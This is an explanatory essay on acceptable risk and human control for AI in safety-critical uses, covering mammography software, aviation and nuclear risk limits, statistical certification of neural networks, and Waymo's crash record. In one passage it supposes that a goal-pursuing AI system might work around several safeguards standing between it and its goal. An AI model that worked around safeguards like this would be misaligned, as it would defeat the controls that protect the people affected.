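# How much loss of human control and how much uncertainty is acceptable before AI is deployed in safety-critical settings

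## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, read medical scans, pick out military targets and help to run industrial plants. These uses are safety-critical because a failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. When an organisation hands one of these jobs to an AI system, people can usually see, decide and undo less of what happens. The organisation must also make this change before anyone fully knows how the system will behave. Engineers, regulators and philosophers disagree about how much loss of control and how much uncertainty a society should accept for the sake of the systems' benefits. No law or standard yet gives a general numerical answer.

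Breast cancer screening programmes across Europe, for example, read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) twice. Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI software for screening, estimates that about 97% of the images are normal. In September 2026 it announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining scans. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, no screening programme has to use this mode. Each programme must therefore decide whether the software may clear scans that no doctor will read.

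A programme that agrees gives up some control, because a radiologist will no longer be there to spot a tumour that the software overlooks. It also takes on uncertainty, because PRAIM, the largest published study behind the certificate, did not test how well the software does alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that PRAIM covered more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's help and 5.7 without it. The Next Web pointed out that the software worked alongside radiologists, who chose for themselves when to use it.

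Loss of human control and uncertainty can each occur without the other. A hospital might know a system's miss rate precisely but have nobody in a position to catch a miss. Or a radiologist might check every scan read by a new system whose miss rate is unknown.

A hospital in the United Kingdom cannot choose to let software report chest X-rays alone, although a product for that purpose already holds a European certificate. British rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

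### Control and oversight

Human control is the ability of people to direct, stop or reverse what a system does in time to affect the outcome. The tightest form is "human in the loop", in which a person approves each action before it takes effect. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that proposes patients for a clinical trial while a researcher confirms each choice. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The paper's example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person. The paper also describes a "human in command", who keeps final authority over the system even where it runs autonomously.

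People can also exercise control beforehand, by setting limits. For some machines this is the only option. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers define what the pump may do and build the limits into its program. This works without a human only if the designers have described every relevant situation in advance, which is possible for a pump but mostly not for a city street. Vara combines preset limits with monitoring. In Vara's account, a safety layer tracks changes in scanning hardware and the rates of cancer detection and recall at each site. When the rates leave their set range, it returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

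People can also review the software's decisions afterwards. Hospitals normally audit radiologists by looking for discrepancies in their reports, and Nash and colleagues note that this check is lost when software replaces the radiologist. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the software has called normal. Whether that amounts to control depends on how soon it happens, because a re-read within a week can bring the patient back for further tests, while one a year later may help only future patients.

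Human oversight is a wider term than human control. It covers people who watch or review a system's behaviour, whether or not they can change it in time. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two by purpose, with control used to prevent failures before or during operation, and oversight used to detect them, remedy them or create incentives to avoid the next one. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs some means of control.

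*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains why timing matters to control. In its account, control depends on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a break anywhere in the loop is enough to lose it. A car at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres in half a second. A safety driver who notices a pedestrian with half a second to spare may have decided to brake, but the car will still hit the pedestrian, so the driver oversees the car without controlling it.

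Human oversight can also fail when the overseer lacks authority. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to tick a box in a process that was not designed to respect their judgement. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour human oversight, concede that people may have little room to override an AI decision in practice.

It also matters what people control. Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in degrees and exists at different levels, so someone can lose it at one level and keep it at another. Vara's safety layer, for example, gives a screening programme control over the software's overall performance at a site but not over individual scans. That control may also come late, because a cancer the software misses today may not become apparent for months.

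### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a hospital knew from long experience that 12 in every 10,000 scans cleared by its software came from women with cancer. It still could not predict the number in the next 10,000, which might be 8 or 16. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that remains even when the odds are known exactly. Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and nobody has measured the software's performance on its images. The rate may still be 12 in 10,000, or it may be 50. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which people could in principle reduce by learning more.

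Something close to the scanner example happened in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Researchers evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 live cases without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live data had shifted enough to require a new cut-off score, which the researchers could not have learned from the past mammograms. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, a "silent trial", for chest X-ray software at five NHS hospital sites.

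Such trials work best on doubts that someone has already thought of. In *Closing the gaps*, a study of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) add "ontological uncertainty", or unknown unknowns, where the people testing a system do not realise that they are missing something. They also point to doubt about the safety argument itself, because the evidence may be weak or the reasoning from it may not hold.

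The balance between chance and epistemic uncertainty depends on the system. Engineers can measure a bounded machine that already exists, so much of the remaining uncertainty is chance. For a system that nobody has built yet, they must reason from its predecessors, its components and established theory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) states that epistemic uncertainty then dominates. Licensing authorities still routinely make high-stakes decisions based on such reasoning.

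### Residual risk and what makes it acceptable

No safety measure removes every danger, and the risk left after people apply the measures they have is called residual risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must ensure that its residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Under the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk, organisations should compare residual risk with a stated tolerance. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that neither text defines "acceptable". A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) leaves the definition to the provider, with the question "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?" The Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, do not apply to AI inside medical devices until August 2028.

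Burton and McDermid found the same gap outside AI law, in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by inadequate design rather than by malfunction. Manufacturers are expected to argue that few enough unknown hazards remain, but the standard gives no guidance on how many are acceptable.

Such a number would be a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which a system may not be used or needs further safeguards. An example would be "no more than 5 missed cancers per 10,000 cleared scans". A risk threshold is easy to confuse with the software's cut-off score, which a hospital adjusts to stay within the limit. Some AI developers substitute a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards.

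Whether people tolerate a risk (usually called social acceptance) is separate from whether the risk is justified (ethical acceptability). Van Lier and colleagues, who take the distinction from a 2017 paper by Taebi, note that people may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Acceptance can also be lacking when a risk is well justified. In a survey by Britain's Royal College of Radiologists that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed AI that works autonomously. Such low support gives a hospital reason to explain itself before it goes ahead with autonomous AI, but does not show that using it would be unjustified.

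Van Lier and colleagues think likelihood and severity are not enough to determine whether a risk is acceptable. They would also consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable those people are, whether the harm can be undone, and who had the power to accept the risk on whose behalf.

### How control and uncertainty combine

For a system with a human overseer, a simple formula ties the two quantities together:

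rate of uncaught dangerous errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the system's dangerous errors that the overseer notices and corrects in time. A system that makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 decisions makes 1,000 such errors in a million decisions. If the overseer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the same system's uncaught errors rise from 100 to 500.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source model on 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre to see what would have happened if it had cleared every scan with a risk score of 0.05 or less. It would have cleared 41,127 scans, including 49 from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The radiologists who originally read these scans had caught 30 of the 49 cancers and missed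 19.

The error rate is about 12 in 10,000, the catch rate is 61%, and between 4 and 5 in 10,000 get past both the model and the radiologist. Without the radiologist, the catch rate is zero and all 12 get through. These radiologists were reading the scans afresh, and someone checking a model's result may catch more or fewer. The formula also leaves out false alarms. On the same 41,127 scans, the radiologists called back 2,444 women who did not have cancer.

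The error rate itself may be uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The average is 5.5 in 1,000, so if the overseer catches 90% of errors, the expected rate of uncaught errors is 5.5 in 10,000. That is 5.5 times the rate for a system known to err once in 1,000 with the same overseer. The true rate of uncaught errors is either 1 or 10 in 10,000. More testing would help show which, although tests can only put bounds on an error rate.

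This calculation assumes that the overseer catches the same share of errors in both cases, which may be too optimistic. The system may err more often because the scans are unfamiliar, and the radiologist may find them hard too. If the catch rate is 90% in the good case and 50% in the bad one, the expected figure rises to 25.5 in 10,000.

Whether automation helps or harms can depend on human performance, which is uncertain. Radiologists with fewer scans to read might find cancers that they now miss among the remaining scans, but nobody knows what percentage they would find. Bernstein and colleagues count 129 such misses at the 0.05 cut-off. If radiologists found 30% of them, they would gain about 39 cancers, more than the 30 that they catch now and automation would miss. If they found only 10%, they would gain 13, and the programme would miss 17 more cancers than it does today.

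### Where the answers divide

Six positions compete over what to do with figures like these.

- An authority should fix a maximum rate of harm as a number, and any system that stays below it may run.
- A system need only do better than the people it replaces.
- Averages are not enough, because whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it.
- Some decisions should stay under human control however good the system's record is.
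- Developers should prove safety first, a view that the committee behind the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes when it asks manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use.
- Deployment should begin on a small scale and remain reversible, since some effects become visible only in use; van Lier and colleagues defend a version of this for robots that keep learning.

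People who hold these positions disagree on four points. They disagree about whether human overseers really reduce the risk, which depends on what share of the AI's errors they catch in practice. They disagree about how much anyone can know about a system's error rate before it is in use. Most would accept more risk in some settings than in others, but for different reasons. They also disagree about whether the final decision should rest with the company that built the system, the hospital that bought it, a regulator, or the patients whose scans it reads.

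## The case for a fixed numerical limit

A fixed limit is a risk threshold that an authority sets before seeing any particular system's results. For example, a screening programme might decide in January to allow software to miss no more than 5 cancers in every 10,000 scans it clears. If a trial in June shows that the software misses 12 in every 10,000, the programme does not deploy it, however much it has already spent.

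It matters that a company sets its limit before it measures the risk, because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know what it is (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). A company with a finished product and a launch date can usually find a reason to treat a measured risk of 12 as close enough to 5, but this is harder if it has already committed to a limit of 5.

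A number also helps an authority treat similar risks consistently. If the authority measures every danger in expected deaths, it can see when it is spending heavily on one and neglecting another of the same size. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would bring this benefit, but a limit obliges someone to act on the estimates. A limit also leaves engineers free to choose how they meet it and lets outsiders check whether they have. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare a numerical limit to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die at lawful speeds.

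### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) demands that a failure be rarer the worse its effects. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for the systems on large aircraft:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
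| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to wait for such a failure, so engineers calculate its probability from the failure rates of parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

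The limit comes from accident records. According to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), an aviation training company, aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once per billion hours (Vertical, *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*).

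The famous number is therefore a limit for each type of failure, not for the whole aircraft. It also relies on a round guess that an aircraft has 100 such types of failure. The FAA traces its values to the Concorde programme and says they are not accident-rate targets. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. It rejects a design that meets the one-in-a-billion limit on paper if experience shows that the failure can happen, or if any single failure could cause a catastrophe. Until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), its rules did not stop it from certifying an aircraft with an undetected fault that could combine with one more to cause a catastrophe. Under its current guidance, once such a fault is present, the chance of the second failure should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per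 flight hour.

### The two British nuclear limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, asked Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988).

HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. It set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which it found was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. Members of the public had not chosen the work, so HSE set their limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time. A risk above the limit is unacceptable even if the cost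 of reducing it would close the business.

HSE set a second bound at 1 in 1,000,000 a year, roughly the risk of electrocution at home. People know about that danger but do not change how they live because of it. HSE calls risks below this level "broadly acceptable", and a regulator need not ask for further improvements to reduce them.

Between the bounds, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant and each faces a risk just under 1 in 10,000 a year. A filter that halves the risk for 20 years would prevent about one death. If the regulator values that at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a filter costing £4 million. ALARP may still require it, because the cost is perhaps not grossly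 more than the benefit. If the neighbours' risk were already 1 in 1,000,000, the same filter would prevent only a hundredth of a death, and ALARP would not require it.

The band addresses the common worry that companies will stop improving once they meet a fixed limit. It also restores some of the discretion that a number was meant to remove, since people can argue about what "grossly" means. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find ALARP vague and think it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

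HSE has also tightened its demands as technology improved. After Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all large industrial plants but adopted 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because designers could achieve it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses the two outer figures, which its *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) applies to the risk that accidents at a site pose to anyone outside it. They are targets to guide inspectors, not legal limits, and an operator may make its case in another way.

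A weakness of this derivation is that it treats what workers put up with as evidence of what is tolerable, although a miner may have no other work to choose. HSE partly guards against this by distinguishing "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk to gain a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling the risk and will reduce it further where possible.

### Stricter limits for larger accidents

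A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between 100 separate deaths and one accident that kills 100 people. Regulators therefore often add a second limit, drawn as a line on a graph with the number of deaths along the bottom and the yearly frequency up the side. Accidents above the line are too frequent for their size.

How much rarer a deadlier accident must be is a moral choice. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows an accident with 10 deaths at most once in 100,000 years, one with 100 deaths at most once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 deaths at most once in a billion years. An accident that is ten times as deadly must therefore be a hundred times as rare. A regulator who cared only about the expected number of deaths would require it to be just ten times as rare.

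HSE's reason for the extra caution is that a large accident also brings disruption, fear and questions about who was responsible, which the same number of scattered deaths would not. But a regulator might save more people by spending the money on preventing common accidents instead of one rare disaster.

HSE looked for comparable dangers here too. After safety improvements, the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames was about 1 in 5,000. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a flood coming over it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that society could demand a lower risk where it had a choice. ONR's present target is much stricter. The yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people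 should be below 1 in 100,000 at any one site, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

The size of an AI accident may depend on how many places run the same software. A faulty update could affect every clinic that installs it, whereas a radiologist's bad day affects only one. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) raises this danger and cites the CrowdStrike crash, in which one security company's update disabled computers around the world. HSE noted a similar problem with reactors, where any plant in a programme could be the one that fails, so a limit for each plant lets the total risk grow as the country builds more.

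These curves are less successful at treating similar risks alike. Many regulators use the same figure for risk to an individual, 1 in 1,000,000 a year, which Koessler and colleagues think is partly because regulators copied one another. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the frequency that regulators accept ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. Stating limits as numbers makes this 100,000-fold difference visible but does not remove it.

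### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues asked whether the numerical risk limits used for reactors and aircraft, which have long accident records, could also work for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). In their example, a risk threshold caps how much a model may raise the chance that criminals use it to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

People who govern AI more often use substitutes that are easier to measure. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers know this number early, but it is only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need closer examination. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for this purpose. A capability threshold, such as the ability to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon,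 is more closely related to risk, but it doesn't account for how many people would try to misuse the model or how well society could defend itself.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk limit to set a capability threshold. A developer would first decide how much risk is too much, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would cross the limit. That level becomes the threshold, and the developer relies mainly on it when deciding whether to release a model.

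Koessler and colleagues would not yet let a risk estimate alone decide whether a system is released. An estimate above the limit would instead prompt a warning to the board or the regulator, or further tests. AI has caused few of the disasters in question, so the estimates depend on models and expert opinion. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments know more about the attackers. A hard limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate experts about each step of an attack, so that nobody can steer the final figure.

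Even wording a threshold is difficult. A cap on the risk that a model adds needs a defined baseline. If every company includes its competitors' models in that baseline, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps rising.

These doubts are weaker for an AI system that does one job. Mammography software has a known task, a known population and failures that people can count. A screening programme could reasonably apply a binding numerical limit directly to this software, even if the developer of a general-purpose model could not do the same for its model.

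Since 2024, the US government has revoked the order that required developers of the largest models to report to it. In April 2026, Levy and Perl found that China's rules and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, like the European and American texts, set no number for acceptable risk and give no method for checking one.

### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose to fill that gap in two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs that the certificate will cover, such as camera images with a certain amount of glare. Engineering cannot supply the probability limit, because it reflects how much harm society will accept. The limit stays the same regardless of where the next system comes from or who built it.

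The developer then tests the system, using a statistical method called RoMA and an extension of it. The test treats the system as a "black box", which means that the tester needs only its inputs and outputs. For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, it would go as follows:

1. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it within the permitted range.
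2. The network gives each variation a set of confidence scores, and the tester records the highest score for a wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, a standard mathematical transformation may make them fit.
4. From the curve, the tester calculates how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
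5. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

With a fixed numerical limit, anyone can repeat the test on the same inputs and confirm or overturn the certificate. This is an advantage over paperwork that describes a company's procedures but includes no claim about how often its product fails.

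Researchers tested RoMA's accuracy by comparing it with an exact count on small, 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%. It took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact count took hours and could not finish within a day on slightly larger networks.

An error below 1% is good enough for many purposes, but not obviously for a limit of one in a billion. If the error is in percentage points, it could be up to ten million times the limit. The result supports using the method for fairly common failures, but does not show that it can measure extremely rare ones.

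Levy and Perl nevertheless set a limit of one failure per billion operating hours for their demonstration, an automatic emergency braking system. They divide this allowance among sun glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often a car meets each. If a car met glare twice an hour and glare received half the allowance, the system could fail in no more than one in 4 billion encounters. Levy and Perl demonstrate the procedure but report no measured failure rate, and they leave a trial on a real deployed system to future work. By the formula they use for sampling error, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion images.

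The method also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after the transformation. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%, but the formal guarantee no longer held. A developer can then ask for a certificate that covers a narrower range of inputs, or count every case, though counting is impractical for large networks. Even when the scores pass the check, a tester will have few or no samples to show whether the curve still fits for one-in-a-billion events, which lie about six standard deviations from the average.

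Another limitation is that the tester starts with images that the network gets right, so the test measures only how easily glare or noise turns a right answer into a wrong one. It does not count pedestrians whom the network misses in clear images. An authority that wanted to limit all missed pedestrians would need a separate measurement.

### When nobody can verify the number

Critics of fixed limits worry that an unverifiable number is worse than none, because seeing it makes people less careful. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on safety-critical systems, think that black-box tests of machine learning provide very low confidence. They would ask for separate judgements of how safe the system is and how sure anyone can be of that.

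A correct calculation can also leave out the danger that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in working out what could go wrong, not to software that departed from its specification. In their worst example, the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control program could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had not dealt properly with that possibility, and two aircraft crashed.

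Defenders of limits can reply that regulators have long allowed for risks they cannot calculate. HSE had no reliable figure for the risk of nuclear operators misunderstanding the state of their plant, but it judged that such errors would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold and allowed for this in its estimate. Designers can also add a simple safeguard to a complicated system. A reactor's protection system only has to stop the reactor, so its reliability is much easier to establish than that of the controls it overrides.

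The objection is also weaker when failures are common enough to count. Among 41,127 American mammograms that a model would have cleared, there were 49 cancers. That puts the true rate for similar scans at roughly 9 to 16 in 10,000, so the model would fail a limit of 5 in 10,000. The same number of scans would be too few to establish a rate of one in a billion.

### When the average hides a group

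Suppose that software misses 3 cancers per 10,000 cleared scans among nine-tenths of women and 23 per 10,000 among the rest. The average is 5, so the software just meets a limit of 5. But one woman in ten faces a risk more than four times the limit, and she cannot tell this from the average that the programme publishes. Levy and Perl's certificate has the same weakness because it averages over images, so a few very fragile ones can go unnoticed among many robust ones.

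Regulators usually address this problem by choosing more carefully whose risk they measure. HSE calls it meaningless to quote the national average risk of dying while hang-gliding, because most people never do it. Its nuclear limit covers any member of the public, including those who live closest to the plant. Koessler and colleagues note that American rules for oil and gas sites set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A screening programme could likewise require software to stay below 5 in every group of women it can identify.

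That reply works only for groups that someone has thought to check, and collecting enough data on small groups takes a long time. It also leaves out who benefits. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living below it while others further away share the benefits. A limit can cap the risk to the people below the dam, but it is not a reason for them to be the ones who bear it.

### When failures are not accidents

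The calculation behind the one-in-a-billion limit works for parts that wear out or break at random. The FAA applies its probabilities only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. Engineers cannot test every state of complex software, so the FAA instead accepts evidence that the developer followed a rigorous process for preventing and finding mistakes. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for a numerical limit on AI errors than it seems.

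A second pump is a useful backup because two separate pumps seldom break in the same hour, but a second copy of a neural network will misread the same images as the first. Using a different design for the backup helps, though HSE reports experiments in which programmers working independently sometimes made similar mistakes. When two systems share mistakes, multiplying their failure rates makes the pair look much safer than it is.

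Random tests show how often a system fails by chance, which can understate how often it fails when an attacker searches for inputs that make it fail. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their certificate, along with inputs outside the approved range. A system that pursues a goal could also defeat the calculation by working around several safeguards because they stand between it and the goal. The staff at Chernobyl did the same when they removed one safety device after another to run a test, so the protections did not fail independently.

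Supporters can answer by setting the limit on harm rather than on the failure of a part. Koessler and colleagues' thresholds already cover deliberate misuse, because they apply to the likelihood of a disaster, whoever causes it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when attacks have no meaningful failure rate, engineers specify the most serious attack the system must withstand and design the defences around it. An authority could do this for a fleet of driverless cars and still state how many deaths it would tolerate. Its evidence would have to come from determined attempts to break in, and from brakes that still work when an attacker controls the software.

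## The case for requiring only that the system beat the people it replaces

A fixed limit can keep a machine out of use even though the people who do the job now are more dangerous. Suppose a regulator allowed driverless cars to cause at most one death per billion miles. A car that caused five would fail, and its passengers would go back to human drivers, who in the United States cause more than ten. A comparative standard would license the car. The argument for it runs as follows:

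1. People already do the job, and their mistakes kill at a known rate.
2. A system with a lower rate would kill fewer people while doing the same work.
3. Whoever keeps such a system out of use therefore lets people die whom it would have saved.

The second premise holds only if the machine does the same work as the people it replaces. Robotaxis may also make trips that nobody would otherwise have driven. A robotaxi that crashes 10% less often per mile than human drivers reduces total crashes only if more than 90% of its miles replace human driving. If it crashes 80% less often, a share above 20% is enough.

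The conclusion also contains the moral claim that a death a regulator fails to prevent is as bad as a death caused by a machine the regulator approved. Someone who thinks the second is worse will want the machine to beat the people it replaces by some margin before licensing it.

It can also be unclear what to compare the machine with. Mammography software that misses more cancers than radiologists do on the scans it clears could still increase the total number found, if radiologists used the time saved to find enough extra cancers elsewhere.

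The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport ministry, concluded that a government may license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called "a positive balance of risks". If they meet that test, the risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to refuse a licence. The commission thought that introducing such cars might be a duty, but it opposed forcing anyone to use them. It also put the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations", so it did not accept a reduction in total harm as the only test.

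### The cost of waiting

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, built a model to estimate how many lives a country would lose by waiting for nearly perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
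| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves simulated 500 such futures. Early release saved more lives in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term. RAND explains that the user supplies the assumptions about how fast cars will improve and spread, so the model does not predict either.

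Slightly safer cars save few lives by themselves. If cars that are 10% safer drove a fifth of all miles, road deaths would fall by about 2%. Early release saves more lives mainly because the cars start replacing human drivers 20 years earlier and become nearly perfect five years earlier. Kalra and Groves assumed that the software learns from experience on many kinds of road, so selling the cars speeds up their improvement. They thought it implausible that the cars would improve as quickly without wide use.

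Events since then have fit neither scenario. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It kept to chosen areas of a few cities, and its total driverless mileage up to June 2026 is less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. Yet its cars already have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A developer can apparently make cars much safer than human drivers without first selling millions of mediocre ones, at least on city streets in good weather. That weakens the case for releasing a car that is only 10% safer, but it also makes it harder to defend delaying one that is much safer.

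Kalra herself thought the right threshold for release was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. She feared that a crash by even a fairly safe car could cause a backlash that halted the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. Her husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time, though RAND states that neither he nor his companies influenced the research.

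### The driverless record so far

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
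| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The human figures come from police records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They count every crash regardless of fault, including injuries to people in other vehicles and on foot.

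Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed work, including Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. One adjustment favours Waymo by raising the human rate for "any injury" crashes, on the assumption that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

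The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower.

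IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two crashes at the overall rate.

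Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the common suspicion that cautious self-driving cars brake so abruptly that other vehicles hit them.

The analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage data and wrote the crash descriptions. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that companies' descriptions sometimes omit an airbag deployment or a police visit that the companies recorded elsewhere in the same report.

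Many of the cars are also empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone aboard, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by 82% too. Empty cars benefit the public because nobody inside can be hurt, but that benefit doesn't apply to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and driving.

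Nobody can yet say whether driverless cars kill fewer people. At the average American rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles, so a difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not compare them separately. It has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test the software only in situations that killed people before, so they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

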